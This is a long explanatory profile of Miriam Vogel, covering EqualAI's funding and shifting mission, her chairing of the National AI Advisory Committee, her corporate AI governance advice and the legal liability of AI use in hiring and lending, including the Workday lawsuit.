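# Miriam Vogel on responsible AI governance, EqualAI and the National AI Advisory Committee

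## Who is Miriam Vogel, and what are EqualAI and the National AI Advisory Committee?

Miriam Vogel is an American lawyer and former Justice Department official who works on responsible AI governance, meaning the rules, roles, tests and records by which an organisation decides whether and how to use an AI system and answers for the results. Since December 2018 she has run EqualAI, a Washington nonprofit that advises companies on AI and gets most of its money from them. From April 2022 until sometime in the first half of 2025, she also chaired the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC), a panel that Congress created to advise the President.

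### From equal pay to implicit bias

Vogel's early career had little to do with technology policy. According to her Brookings biography, she clerked in the federal courts in Denver after law school at Georgetown, practised entertainment and corporate law at Sheppard Mullin in Los Angeles, and then became associate general counsel at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute. Under President Obama she served in the White House as acting director of Justice and Regulatory Affairs, where she led the Equal Pay Task Force, which aimed to narrow the pay gap between women and men. She then became Associate Deputy Attorney General at the Justice Department, where she worked on intellectual property theft, the department's budgets and an implicit bias training programme that later led her to AI.

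Implicit bias is a stereotype or generalisation about a group that affects a person's judgement without their knowing it. In a memo to staff on 27 June 2016, Sally Yates, then Deputy Attorney General and Vogel's boss, explained the department's interest in the subject. She wrote that such bias can change where investigators look for evidence and how they analyse it, and that they can't compensate for something they don't notice (Yates, 2016, *Implicit Bias Training*).

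The Department of Justice said the programme would train more than 23,000 agents of the FBI, the Drug Enforcement Administration, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives and the US Marshals Service, along with about 5,800 lawyers in the 94 US Attorney's Offices. The department's existing programme for state and local police had trained about 2,600 officers since 2010. Attendance was mandatory, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Department of Justice is making over 28,000 employees confront implicit racial biases* (2016). Yates and the agency heads took the first session the day after the announcement, and supervisors and then line agents were to follow over a year or more.

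Each law enforcement agency got three versions of the course, for executives, supervisors and line agents. Participants studied the research on implicit bias and how such bias can affect policing decisions, and did interactive exercises about their own assumptions. The Department of Justice's *FAQs on Implicit Bias* calls the setting a "blame-free environment". Supervisors also covered hiring and promotion.

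Later biographies credit Vogel with leading the "creation and development" of this training, but the department's FAQ lists Lorie Fridell, a former research director of the Police Executive Research Forum, and her team as the developers of the law enforcement courses, which they based on a model they already taught to police. The accounts are consistent if Vogel ran the project from Yates's office and Fridell's team wrote the material. Vogel described her role in roughly those terms in *Testimony of Miriam Vogel* (2021), telling a House task force on AI that she had led "the effort to create" the training under Yates's direction. The 28,000 figure is a plan from launch day, not a count of people who finished the training. Before its agents had taken the course, the department said it was confident that training could counter the effects of bias.

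### "An age-old issue" in a new medium

In the same October 2021 testimony, Vogel called implicit bias in AI "an age-old issue that is surfacing in a new medium", now at scale and with graver potential effects. Her main example was mortgage lending. Algorithms that judge creditworthiness can rely on data that act as proxies for race and class, and so repeat the country's history of housing discrimination. Because a lender's scoring system applies the same skew to everyone who applies, it affects more people than a single prejudiced loan officer would.

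People choose which problem an AI system should solve, collect the data, and design, develop and test the system. Vogel calls these the "human touch points" of the AI lifecycle. Her working thesis is that bias can enter at any of them, because each team is limited by its own experience and the data already reflect past decisions. Her view is closest to the Justice Department training in holding that bias need not be intentional. The department also told its agents that bias requires only knowledge of the stereotype, not animus.

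The parallel is weaker when it comes to correcting bias. The 2016 course relied on people noticing and correcting their own bias, which a credit model can't do. Vogel's answer is that the people around the system should look for harmful bias at every stage of its life. That makes correcting bias a management question, which explains how someone with her background ended up advising companies.

### Who founded EqualAI, and who pays for it

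Robert LoCascio founded EqualAI while he was chief executive of LivePerson, a company that sells automated and human customer chat to large brands. LoCascio's *Thousands of Sexist AI Bots Could Be Coming* (2018), a *Fortune* commentary published that May, describes how he overheard his two-year-old daughter bark orders at Amazon's Alexa and worried about what a female-voiced servant was teaching her. A month later he launched the initiative at the Cannes advertising festival. LivePerson's *Business Leaders Call For New Ethical Standards Within AI* (2018) lists Arianna Huffington, the Wikipedia founder Jimmy Wales and the computer scientist Justine Cassell among its backers. Vogel became its first executive director that December. In LivePerson's *Former White House Official and Associate Deputy Attorney General Miriam Vogel* (2018), she said the job blended the work of her whole career, "identifying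 and eradicating inequality".

Most of EqualAI's money comes from corporate members. LivePerson's *Business leaders commemorate anniversary of EqualAI and its new leadership role* (2022) named LivePerson, Verizon and the software company SAS among its members. EqualAI's tax filing for 2024, which the data site Siviq reproduces, shows revenue of $542,701, of which $500,000 was membership dues. Another $15,000 came from the badge programme, a course in AI governance for executives. EqualAI had five employees and spent $280,730 more than it took in. LoCascio left the board in October 2024.

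EqualAI is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US tax category for business leagues and trade associations, not a charity. According to the filing, its purpose is to advance the "common interest" of businesses that build or use AI, chiefly through standards and policy on AI governance. Voting members elect the board. A separate charitable arm, the EqualAI Charitable Foundation, aims to educate the public about AI, according to Charity Navigator's *Equalai Charitable Foundation*.

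Vogel speaks for a group that companies fund and partly control. In a profile for TheBridge, a network for people in technology and policy, she described EqualAI as "a convenor" of industry and government, and said she saw no other way to get properly targeted rules and corporate fixes. She has never presented it as a watchdog. Readers can accept her view and still keep the funding in mind when she says what companies ought to do.

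### How the mission changed

EqualAI has broadened its description of itself since Cannes. In June 2018 its main target was gender bias, though LoCascio also called for standards that would avoid racial and ethnic bias. In October 2021 Vogel told Congress that the organisation's "express purpose" was "reducing unconscious bias in AI systems", without singling out gender, and her examples included race, class and religion. LivePerson's *EqualAI shares Algorithmic Impact Assessment Tool, additional resources for business leaders* (2023) still used the phrase "unconscious bias" in March 2023.

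Later descriptions of EqualAI omit the word "bias". An undated biography from Vogel's time as committee chair, LivePerson's *Miriam Vogel*, says EqualAI aims to "reduce harms from and promote responsible governance of" AI. A press release of 28 January 2025, published by EEJournal as *EqualAI Launches New AI Literacy Initiative* (2025), described an organisation that helps companies and policymakers adopt governance frameworks "that foster innovation and enable responsible AI adoption". The initiative, partly funded by a grant from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, focused on AI literacy, which means understanding AI well enough to notice when it is in use, question it and decide when to rely on it. A later biography, ASU+GSV Summit's *Miriam Vogel*, puts adoption first, describing EqualAI as the nonprofit that "enables broader AI adoption through AI literacy". The cover of EqualAI's *AI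 Governance Playbook* (2026), a guide for company boards, advertises it as a way to "transform governance into competitive advantage".

Neither Vogel nor EqualAI gives a reason for the change in any of these statements. The new administration may explain part of the change, since the January 2025 release came out eight days after President Trump took office. It can't explain all of it, because the "reduce harms" biography names a previous co-host of Vogel's podcast and so must be older than that release.

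EqualAI's mission has also been more continuous than its slogans suggest. In 2021 Vogel was already offering companies "responsible AI governance" as a way to reduce bias. Governance later became the purpose in its own right, with innovation and adoption as the benefits, and the mission statement no longer mentions bias. Her 2025 speaker biography for the D.C. Bar even says that EqualAI was "created to" help organisations put AI governance into practice in support of innovation and broader adoption, although the founders announced a quite different purpose in 2018.

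### The National AI Advisory Committee

Vogel's public role came through the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law in January 2021 as part of the annual defence authorisation act (House Science Committee, 2026). Section 5104 of the Act required the Secretary of Commerce to set up an advisory committee on AI. The text, available in PolicyRisk's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee*, lists thirteen subjects for advice. They include American competitiveness, the state of the science "including progress toward artificial general intelligence", effects on workers, international cooperation, and who is responsible when an AI system breaks existing law.

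The committee can only give advice. It must report to the President and specified congressional committees at least once every three years, but it cannot write rules, spend programme money or investigate a company. Section 5104 does not require the President to act on its reports or answer them. Members from outside government are unpaid but can claim travel expenses. The first report was due by 1 January 2022, but the committee had no members by then.

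The Commerce Department appointed the committee's members that April. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce Appoints 27 Members to National AI Advisory Committee* names 27, though some accounts give the number as 26. Vogel was chair and James Manyika of Google was vice chair. Twelve members came from companies, including Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, IBM, Salesforce and Anthropic. Seven were academics. The other eight, including Vogel, came from nonprofits, policy groups, a trade association and the labour federation AFL-CIO.

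This mix follows the law, which calls for members from industry, universities, civil society and federal laboratories. Two of Vogel's fellow members, Susan Gonzales of AIandYou and Reggie Townsend of SAS, also belonged to EqualAI's leadership, and SAS was one of EqualAI's paying members. Together with Vogel, they made up three of the committee's 27 members, far too few to control it, but the overlap may partly explain any similarities between its recommendations and EqualAI's.

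The chair's only statutory duty was to establish a subcommittee on AI in law enforcement, covering bias, facial recognition, data security and civil rights. ExecutiveGov reported that Vogel formally created it at the committee's first meeting, in May 2022, where she and Manyika also led the members' discussion. The chair otherwise guided the committee's work, and the RAI Institute, a responsible-AI nonprofit on whose board Vogel then sat, described her as directing the committee's recommendations to the President together with Manyika. Those recommendations came from the committee as a whole, so a statement in one of its reports is not necessarily Vogel's own view.

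The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that provides the committee's staff support, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework is voluntary guidance on how organisations can find and deal with the risks of their AI systems. It divides this work into four functions: govern (settle who is responsible), map (work out the context and who could be harmed), measure (test and track the risks) and manage (act on them in order of priority). Vogel had a small part in its early development through EqualAI, which moderated a panel at a NIST workshop in October 2021.

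### When she left, and whether the committee still exists

No public announcement gives the date Vogel stopped being chair, but the evidence places it between late January and June 2025. On 28 January 2025, EEJournal published an EqualAI release that called her the current chair. By June, her D.C. Bar biography read "formerly served as Chair". An interviewer still introduced her as chair in September 2025, probably from an older biography, because the ASU+GSV Summit text, which mentions her October 2025 book on AI governance, also puts the post in the past tense.

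Vogel's term may have run out. The Commerce Department gave the four members it added in September 2024 three-year terms, renewable once, according to ExecutiveGov's *Commerce Department Names New National AI Advisory Committee Members* (2024). If the first members had the same terms, Vogel's would have ended in April 2025, inside the window. This is an inference from the rules, and neither she nor the department has confirmed it.

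The committee still exists in law, but it is unclear whether it is active. Federal advisory committees normally expire after two years unless somebody renews them, and Congress exempted this one from that rule. Akin Gump's *NIST NAIAC Issues Draft Recommendations on AI Policy Issues* (2025) describes the committee's last known action, a vote on 28 January 2025 in favour of a draft report for the incoming Trump administration. NIST's page, *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)*, was last updated on 22 July 2026 and lists no scheduled meetings. NIST still invites nominations there, and adds that members may be asked for advice on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The page no longer lists the committee's members, so anyone who wants to know who they are has to write to NIST.

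## What does Vogel ask companies to do about AI risk?

Vogel bases her advice to companies on her view that bias can enter at any human decision in the AI lifecycle. A single check before launch will therefore miss much of it. In her 2021 testimony, she was optimistic because people can also find and remove bias at any point where they can introduce it.

### The mortgage example

Her main example, mortgage lending, is weaker evidence than she made it sound. She linked her claim about approval algorithms to an August 2021 news story about "secret bias" in them. The story drew on an analysis by The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology. Martinez (2021) explained in *How We Investigated Racial Disparities in Federal Mortgage Data* that the reporters ran a regression on about 2.4 million applications for conventional home loans from 2019 to compare applicants with similar incomes,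 debts and loan sizes. Lenders were 1.8 times as likely to deny Black applicants as comparable White ones. The figure was 1.7 for Native American applicants, 1.5 for Asian and Pacific Islander applicants and 1.4 for Latino applicants.

Those numbers describe what lenders decided. The regression controlled for which automated underwriting system a lender used, but not for what that system recommended. A loan officer who overruled a favourable recommendation would therefore look the same in the results as an algorithm that produced an unfavourable one. The reporters also had no credit scores, which the government collects but doesn't release, and lenders said the scores would explain the gap. Most lenders rely on software from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-backed companies that buy about half of American mortgages. In their entry for the Online Journalism Awards, the reporters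 conceded that nobody outside the two companies knows exactly how that software weighs an application.

In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (2024), Federal Reserve researchers Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo used confidential records from 2018 and 2019 that included credit scores and the algorithms' recommendations. The underwriting systems recommended approval less often for Black and Hispanic applicants, although they are not allowed to use race or a stand-in for it such as neighbourhood. Black applicants' credit scores averaged over 40 points lower than White applicants', and differences in risk of this kind explained most of the gap in denials. The unexplained gap was about 2 percentage points for Black applicants and 1 point for Hispanic and Asian applicants. This probably overstates unequal treatment, because the unexplained gap nearly vanished at the least strict lenders,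 which suggests that stricter ones were reacting to risks missing from the data.

Bhutta and colleagues counted different treatment as discrimination only when people had the same recorded risk. They accept that differences in risk come partly from discrimination elsewhere, such as in the labour market. Their findings therefore don't contradict Vogel's broad point that a system can perpetuate old inequalities without anyone intending it. But the analysis behind the story she cited couldn't establish her narrower claim that mortgage algorithms assess people using proxies for race and class.

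Better evidence of unequal treatment by an AI system came later, though it concerns language models rather than the software lenders were using in 2021. Consumer Law & Policy Blog's *Study finds large language models produce racial disparities in mortgage lending* describes an experiment by Donald Bowen and three colleagues, who gave language models real loan applications and varied the applicant's race and credit score. The models recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical ones. Vogel recommends that companies run the same kind of test, putting hypothetical cases to the system and checking whether its answers change.

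### The five pillars

The EqualAI Framework, which Vogel set out in the same testimony, has five "pillars". One of them, "Invest in the pipeline", concerns who learns to build AI. She pointed out that only 22 states had school standards for computer science, and praised groups such as Girls Who Code. A single company can do little about this, and she addressed most of her requests on it to Congress.

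To "hire and promote with your values", companies should train managers to recognise implicit bias, consider a broad range of candidates and keep a person involved in decisions that software supports. They should also continue to test hiring software with invented candidates, because a system that keeps learning can pick up new biases.

For the third pillar, "Evaluate your data", Vogel gives four questions:

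1. How representative is the data set?
2. Does the model built on it account for biases?
3. How accurate are the predictions?
4. For whom could this system fail?

Where a company can't fill a gap in its data, she wants it at least to tell the people who will use the system.

"Test your AI" has the most detail. A testing plan should have five elements:

1. the values and biases the company will test for
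2. the lifecycle stages at which it will test
3. how often it will test
4. a written record of the findings as each stage ends
5. a designated person who owns the work, answers questions and passes new problems up

The last pillar, "Redefine the team", asks companies to have a product tested before release by people whom the builders or the data underrepresent.

The framework sets no limit on how unequal a system's results may be, so a company that follows all five pillars still has to decide for itself when a system is too biased to release.

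### Do mixed teams build fairer systems?

Much of the framework depends on the idea that it matters who builds AI. Vogel told Congress that, according to research, homogeneous teams "are more likely to generate biased algorithms than diverse teams". She supported this with links to press articles, including an opinion piece in *American Banker*. A field experiment from ten months earlier had more complicated results.

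Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, had about 400 machine learning engineers, most of them on a university bootcamp, each write an algorithm to predict people's maths ability from details on a job application. One group received representative training data, and the other three received data with realistic gaps. Of those three, one received only the data, another also received a reminder that algorithms can be biased, and the third received the reminder and a jargon-free guide to correcting for the gaps. The researchers then ran the algorithms on 20,000 people whose real scores they knew. They also tested whether changing only a person's gender changed the prediction.

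Biased data caused most of the biased predictions. Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, members of minorities or engineers who scored low on a test of implicit bias wrote less biased code. These findings weaken the case for the pipeline pillar and for the idea, which Vogel brought from the Justice Department, that individuals' unconscious bias is a main part of the problem.

But men tended to make the same mistakes as other men. When the researchers averaged predictions across genders, the errors overlapped less and the predictions improved. On this evidence, a mixed team helps because its members make different mistakes, and the company benefits only if it combines their work.

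The experiment has limits. The researchers averaged finished algorithms instead of having engineers debate a design together, and only about 5% of the engineers were Black or Latino. The engineers also didn't choose the problem they worked on, which is where a varied team might matter most. Still, a company choosing where to spend first would do better to start with its data. Good data also made the engineers work harder, which produced a third of the improvement.

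### AI hygiene

Vogel later condensed much of this into the phrase "AI hygiene". *5 ways to avoid artificial intelligence bias with 'responsible AI'* (Firth-Butterfield and Vogel, 2022) used it for routine testing during development and use. Kay Firth-Butterfield led the World Economic Forum's work on AI at the time. In a 2024 interview with Kimberly Nevala on the podcast Pondering AI, Vogel widened the phrase to include having somebody accountable, a clear record of what the company tested and when, and a note of the uses and people the system was built for. With that note, a company can work out for whom the system might fail. For example, a voice assistant designed with only hearing customers in mind will shut out deaf ones.

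The 2022 article recommends that the named owner be an executive and that the company judge the people who do this work on how well they do it. The documentation should work like a nutrition label, showing later testers and outside users where the training data came from and which groups it underrepresents. Vogel added in the interview that somebody has to update this label as the system changes. Firth-Butterfield and Vogel compare audits to dentist visits, which are unwelcome but routine. They also want every team planning an AI product to fill in a short questionnaire, with poor scores going to an ethics committee.

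Many companies first have to find out that they use AI. Vogel says that when executives deny it, she sends them to their human resources department, and "100% of the time" they come back having found some. Her evidence is anecdotal, but EqualAI's *AI Governance Playbook for Boards* (2026) cites a National Association of Corporate Directors survey in which only 23% of the boards that responded had checked where their company uses AI. The playbook also reports that 36% of boards have adopted a formal governance framework and just 6% have set measures for management to report against.

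The playbook therefore starts with an inventory of AI uses, which should include those nobody authorised. The board then sorts these uses by risk, with decisions about jobs, housing, credit or health care near the top. Policies for deciding whether to launch a system, handling incidents, managing suppliers and retiring systems safely come next. The idea of including diverse perspectives ran through most of the framework in 2021, but here it is one entry in a list of about fifteen.

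### The badge programme

EqualAI teaches these practices to senior executives in a course it launched with the World Economic Forum in 2021. For the September 2023 group, it advertised a session on the ethics of AI design with Cathy O'Neil, who wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction*. Kathy Baxter of Salesforce was to cover how to judge whether a feature is safe to launch, and speakers from Google and Microsoft would explain tools for detecting bias. Lawyers, congressional staff and a NIST researcher dealt with law and policy. Participants have come from companies including Verizon, Amazon Web Services, PepsiCo and Stanley Black & Decker.

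EqualAI had planned the course for people in one type of job. Vogel told Pondering AI that different companies turned out to make different people responsible for AI, so lawyers, privacy officers, data chiefs and engineers took the same class. She called this her "small experiment" in bringing different perspectives together and said every participant had found it useful.

In 2023 participants helped write a governance framework. TechRepublic's *EqualAI Releases 11 Principles for Responsible AI Governance* lists its six pillars: values, accountability, documentation, defined processes, reviews that include marginalised communities, and monitoring. The list no longer includes education and hiring, which were the first two pillars in 2021.

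No published evidence shows that the course changes what companies do. EqualAI offers testimonials, but no figures on whether participants' companies test more systems, find more bias or cancel more launches afterwards. Meghna Sinha, then Verizon's vice president for AI and data, said the sessions had shaped how to prioritise problems. Reggie Townsend of SAS said the course had helped speed up his company's ethics work, but he is also part of EqualAI's leadership.

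The Columbia experiment gives some reason for caution about training in general. Engineers who understood the technical guide reduced bias, but most didn't follow it, and overall the group given the guide produced worse algorithms than the group given only a reminder. Executives on a voluntary course may be more motivated than students doing homework, but someone would have to measure the results to know whether training works better for them.

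### Governance or reputation management?

A company can adopt the language of responsible AI without changing much. When EqualAI released its participants' advice in October 2023, Axios' *Practical steps for companies to do AI right* (2023) called "responsible AI" a "go-to slogan" and counted more than 40 other organisations, frameworks and policy papers in the field. Axios wrote that the new paper might complement them "or simply add to the clutter". EqualAI's own marketing invites doubt about whether companies will change. Its course page promised to help executives "ensure their brand is known for its responsible and inclusive practices", a reputation a company could gain without adopting the practices.

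Vogel told Axios that companies that waited a year or two would be too late, and that the NIST AI Risk Management Framework takes them only part of the way to putting governance into practice. In the Pondering AI interview, she argued that responsible AI helps a company keep its staff and reach more customers, while a harmful system can do damage to its reputation that is hard to repair. She also cites legal liability as a motive.

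This explains why a company might act sincerely out of self-interest, but self-interest is a weaker motive when the harm doesn't affect the company. A job applicant who never learns that software rejected her, for example, won't complain or take her business elsewhere. Vogel proposed a better remedy in 2021, when she told Congress that routine external audits with public results should be expected. The 2026 playbook has managers report to the board but doesn't ask companies to publish their audits. Without such an outside check, customers and regulators can hardly tell a company that governs its AI well from one that only says it does.

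### *Governing the Machine*

Vogel's fullest account of how companies should govern AI is *Governing the Machine*, which Bloomsbury published in October 2025. She wrote it with Ray Eitel-Porter, who used to run Accenture's responsible AI practice, and Paul Dongha, who holds a similar post at the bank NatWest. The book's method is joint work, so some details may not be Vogel's own ideas.

In the order given by its contents list on Perlego, *Governing the Machine* (2025) first compares existing risk frameworks and merges them into one map of risks. A company then writes its principles and policies, decides who is accountable and trains its staff. Next it makes an inventory of its AI systems and puts each through checkpoints and an assessment. It chooses controls and the software to track them only after these steps. Dongha recommends a governance, risk and compliance system for the tracking,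 so that managers can see every AI system, deployed or in development, in one place.

The map has nine areas of risk. Hipolito (2025), in *New book urges stronger AI governance for business leaders*, lists them as:

- accuracy and reliability
- fairness and bias
- explainability and transparency
- accountability
- privacy
- security
- intellectual property and confidentiality
- effects on the workforce
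- effects on the environment

Dongha's own summary differs slightly, adding safety and combining the workforce and the environment. Bias is one of nine risks on both lists, whereas in 2021 it was the reason for having governance.

The book has received plenty of praise but apparently no independent review in the press or a scholarly journal. The praise doesn't show whether the method prevents failures. The publisher quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who suggests that readers could otherwise pay consultants "gazillions of dollars" for something less useful. The book also made the shortlist for the Business Book Awards 2026, and an early reader on Goodreads called it "timely and essential".

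### Fear, trust and literacy

Vogel uses the same nine categories to talk about the public's fears. In a September 2025 Tech Brew interview, *This AI safety leader says it's a mistake to think of AI as unregulated*, she mentioned people who worry about privacy, invented answers or their jobs, and students who avoid AI because of its environmental impact. She thinks fear "shows judgment" and blames those who promote AI for not addressing it properly.

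Vogel wants companies to tell people that they already use AI, that their fears are rational, and what they stand to gain. She thinks a company should name the fear and discuss how to reduce the risk before it talks about benefits. It should do all this in one conversation, because people too often discuss risk and opportunity separately.

Vogel tries to hold that conversation in public on her EqualAI podcast, *In AI We Trust?* Firth-Butterfield and Vogel recall that O'Neil discussed the hazards of relying on AI when that isn't warranted, while Congressman Don Beyer was enthusiastic about what AI could do for policymaking. In another episode, three graduates of Vogel's course, from Verizon, Amazon Web Services and LivePerson, discussed the paper they had written with EqualAI.

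AI literacy as Vogel describes it doesn't require computer science. Her example is a government purchasing officer, who needs to know what to ask a supplier and how to push back on a vague answer. The officer also needs a supervisor who understands why a concern matters. For everyone else, she suggests asking how AI could help and whether the system was built "for this use and this user, me".

Vogel told Pondering AI that "abstinence is not an option", which is the hardest part of her position to accept. For an employer or a school district, this is mostly a statement of fact, since AI is already in the software they buy. It's less obvious for an individual. Vogel told Tech Brew that people who consciously avoid AI hold themselves back, but a student who objects to its energy use may have weighed the benefits and still prefer to go without. Vogel does leave some room for that choice, answering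 "Absolutely" when Nevala suggested that literacy includes knowing when not to engage with an AI system.

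## Why does Vogel say existing law already governs AI, and what new rules has she sought?

Vogel also bases her case for governance on legal risk. Few American statutes mention AI, but laws against age discrimination or false advertising apply to a company's conduct whatever tool it uses. She told Pondering AI in 2024 that too many people think of AI as "the wild west". She has still asked for new rules since 2021, because general laws leave much unclear.

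### Old laws, new tool

Vogel made the full argument in *Is Your Use of AI Violating the Law?*, a 2024 article of about 100 pages in a New York University law journal. She wrote it with Michael Chertoff, a former Homeland Security Secretary; Jim Wiley, then EqualAI's legal and research director; and Rebecca Kahn, a law student who had worked at EqualAI. They conclude that using AI "does not preclude, and could at times invite, legal liability", both for companies that build a system and for those that buy or license one. In support, they point to an American Bar Association resolution against shifting legal responsibility to an algorithm, but a lawyers' association can't make law, so the argument depends on the statutes and cases they cite.

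The main consumer protection statute is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. In 2021, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used it against Everalbum, a photo storage company, alleging that the company had misled users about their control over facial recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts, despite promising to delete them. The settlement required Everalbum to delete the data and the algorithms it had built with that data. This can hurt an AI company more than a fine because the company loses its product.

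The civil rights example is a 2022 case under the Fair Housing Act. The Justice Department alleged that a Meta advertising tool relied partly on race, religion and sex to determine which Facebook users saw housing ads. Meta settled and stopped using the tool for those ads.

On privacy, Vogel and colleagues describe a case under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which requires a parent's consent before an online service collects personal data from a child under 13. The government said the company formerly called Weight Watchers had marketed its Kurbo weight-loss app to children as young as eight and collected their data illegally. The company paid $1.5 million and had to destroy any algorithms derived from the data.

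Contract law matters most to a company that buys AI. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, the model law that states have adopted for sales, ready-made software with an AI feature would probably count as a "good". The sale would then carry implied warranties, such as a promise that the product is of ordinary quality. Sellers can disclaim these warranties, and Vogel and colleagues expect AI developers to try. If they do, a buyer that has to compensate its own customers may be unable to recover the money from the seller.

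Intellectual property was the least settled field when they wrote. Their examples include Ross Intelligence, which copied Westlaw's summaries of court cases to train a rival legal search tool. In 2023 a judge left a jury to decide whether this was fair use, the doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying. A federal appeals court ruled against Ross in September 2026 but distinguished its tool from generative AI, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026), so the question remains open for chatbots.

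These cases support Vogel's basic point, but three of the four ended in settlements, which show what an agency could get a company to accept rather than how a court would have ruled. Two of the cases also had little to do with how AI works. Everalbum allegedly broke a promise to delete photos, and Kurbo collected children's data without permission. Harder cases arise when a system makes a harmful decision that nobody intended, and Vogel and her colleagues admit there are large gaps here. They don't know, for example, whether courts will hold the owner, the manufacturer or the software designer responsible when a self-driving car crashes.

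They also repeat Vogel's 2021 claim about biased mortgage algorithms, although The Markup's analysis behind it covered only lenders' decisions.

### An employer buys a hiring tool

Suppose an employer buys software to rank job applicants, and it rejects most of those over 50. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act protects people aged 40 and over. The nearest precedent in the article is the case of iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, alleged that the company had programmed its recruiting software to reject older applicants. In 2023 iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 to people it had turned away.

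That was a fairly easy case, because the EEOC could point to an age rule in the software. A tool bought from a vendor is more likely to discriminate indirectly, for instance by marking down people who graduated long ago. Applicants would then have to rely on disparate impact, the doctrine that a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification. Courts disagree on whether job applicants can bring such claims over age. Two federal appeals courts held that they can't, in *Villarreal v. R.J. Reynolds* (2016) and *Kleber v. CareFusion* (2019). An applicant in Chicago may therefore have no federal claim over a tool that an applicant in San Francisco can challenge.

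The employer is the most obvious defendant. In May 2023 guidance on race and sex discrimination, the EEOC told employers they could be liable for a biased tool even if another company had developed it. It had said the same about disability a year earlier, jointly with the Justice Department. The vendor may be liable too if it acts as the employer's agent. An employer that has to pay can try to recover the money from the vendor if the contract allows it.

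Several records would help to settle what happened:

- the vendor's account of its training data and the age groups it tested
- the employer's own tests, using invented candidates who differ only in age
- the features the employer switched on, and its reason for each criterion
- a log of which applicants the software scored, and who made the final decision

Good records let an employer correct a problem early or show a legitimate reason for a criterion. They can also hurt the employer if a test revealed the skew and nobody acted, because the applicants' lawyers will want that test as evidence.

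Not knowing how an algorithm works is not much of a defence either. Vogel and colleagues describe how Houston's school district dismissed teachers whom a private company's algorithm had rated "ineffective", although the company kept the algorithm secret even from the district. In 2017 a federal court agreed with the teachers that due process entitled them to enough information to check their scores. Private employers don't owe their staff constitutional due process, but they would also find it hard to justify a score that the vendor won't explain.

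### Who pays, the user or the vendor?

"The user is the one who will be found liable," Vogel told Pondering AI. She attributed this view to the EEOC, which she said didn't think its civil rights laws applied as well to big technology companies, except for their internal use of AI. The best-known lawsuit over AI in hiring contradicts both her claim about liability and her account of the EEOC's position.

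Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells human resources software, in February 2023. He said its screening tools had kept him out of more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disability. He didn't sue the employers. When Workday asked the court to dismiss the case, the EEOC sided with Mobley. According to Workforce Bulletin's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII*, the agency argued that Workday was both an employment agency and an agent of the employers, who had delegated important parts of hiring to it.

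The court accepted half of this argument in July 2024. According to the law firm Seyfarth, it rejected the employment agency theory because nothing in the complaint showed that Workday recruited or solicited candidates. But it let the case continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024), from the law firm Cooley, calls this a landmark decision.

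In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed other applicants to join the age claim against Workday, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin allowed a claim to proceed that the software screened people out using signs of disability, such as gaps in their work history. She also ruled that California's discrimination law could protect applicants in other states because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters, according to *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal. Workday denies the claims and says its tools look only at qualifications.

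Workday's latest defence closely resembles Vogel's 2024 account of the law. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises filings of 10 November 2026 in which Workday calls itself a software vendor that "made none of the decisions" the applicants are challenging. Workday wants the court to break up the age group and refuse to certify classes that could include millions of people. It argues that no evidence shows its AI ever scored most of those who joined. It also says applicants reported the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that hadn't. The applicants' expert did not analyse age, because the data they had obtained didn't include it.

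Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

Vogel was therefore wrong to suggest that only the user is exposed to liability. Her advice to employers is sounder, because a vendor's liability as an agent doesn't excuse the employer that hired it. If Workday persuades the court that its customers make the decisions, future applicants will have more reason to sue those customers. The 2024 article avoids her mistake by warning "all AI actors" to consider their own liability.

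### The agencies change course

Much of Vogel's argument in 2023 and 2024 relied on promises from federal agencies. In April 2023 the EEOC, the FTC, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division jointly said they would use their existing powers against bias in automated systems. Vogel called such statements "historic". She told Washington AI Network (2023), a podcast, that the Justice Department would enforce civil rights law whether or not a company intended or knew about a discriminatory result.

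The Trump administration abandoned that promise. The EEOC removed its AI guidance from its website in January 2025. In April, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed federal agencies to deprioritise enforcement based on disparate impact, the doctrine that covers unintended discrimination. In September, the Associated Press reported that the EEOC would close its pending disparate-impact cases by the end of the month.

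The president can't repeal a statute by executive order, so the laws Vogel cited still apply. Federal agencies can still pursue deliberate discrimination, and individuals can sue over unintended discrimination, as Mobley's case shows. But companies face less legal risk, since most rejected applicants can't investigate a hiring system the way a federal agency can.

By the time Vogel spoke to Tech Brew in September 2025, her emphasis had shifted from agencies to courts. She listed contracts, torts, product liability, intellectual property and privacy among the laws that apply to AI. She did not name civil rights law, though she added "and so forth" and Tech Brew had edited the interview.

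### A "sure thing"

In that interview Vogel called a significant increase in liability "a sure thing", given the potential harms and "the deep pockets involved". She advised companies not to wait for court rulings or state laws, because building a governance system often takes 18 months to two years.

She had been careless with such numbers before, telling Washington AI Network in 2023 that AI litigation had risen about a hundredfold in a year. The article she co-wrote cites a much smaller increase from Stanford's AI Index, which counted just over 100 American cases in 2022, 6.5 times as many as in 2016. She may have mistaken the number of cases for the rate of increase.

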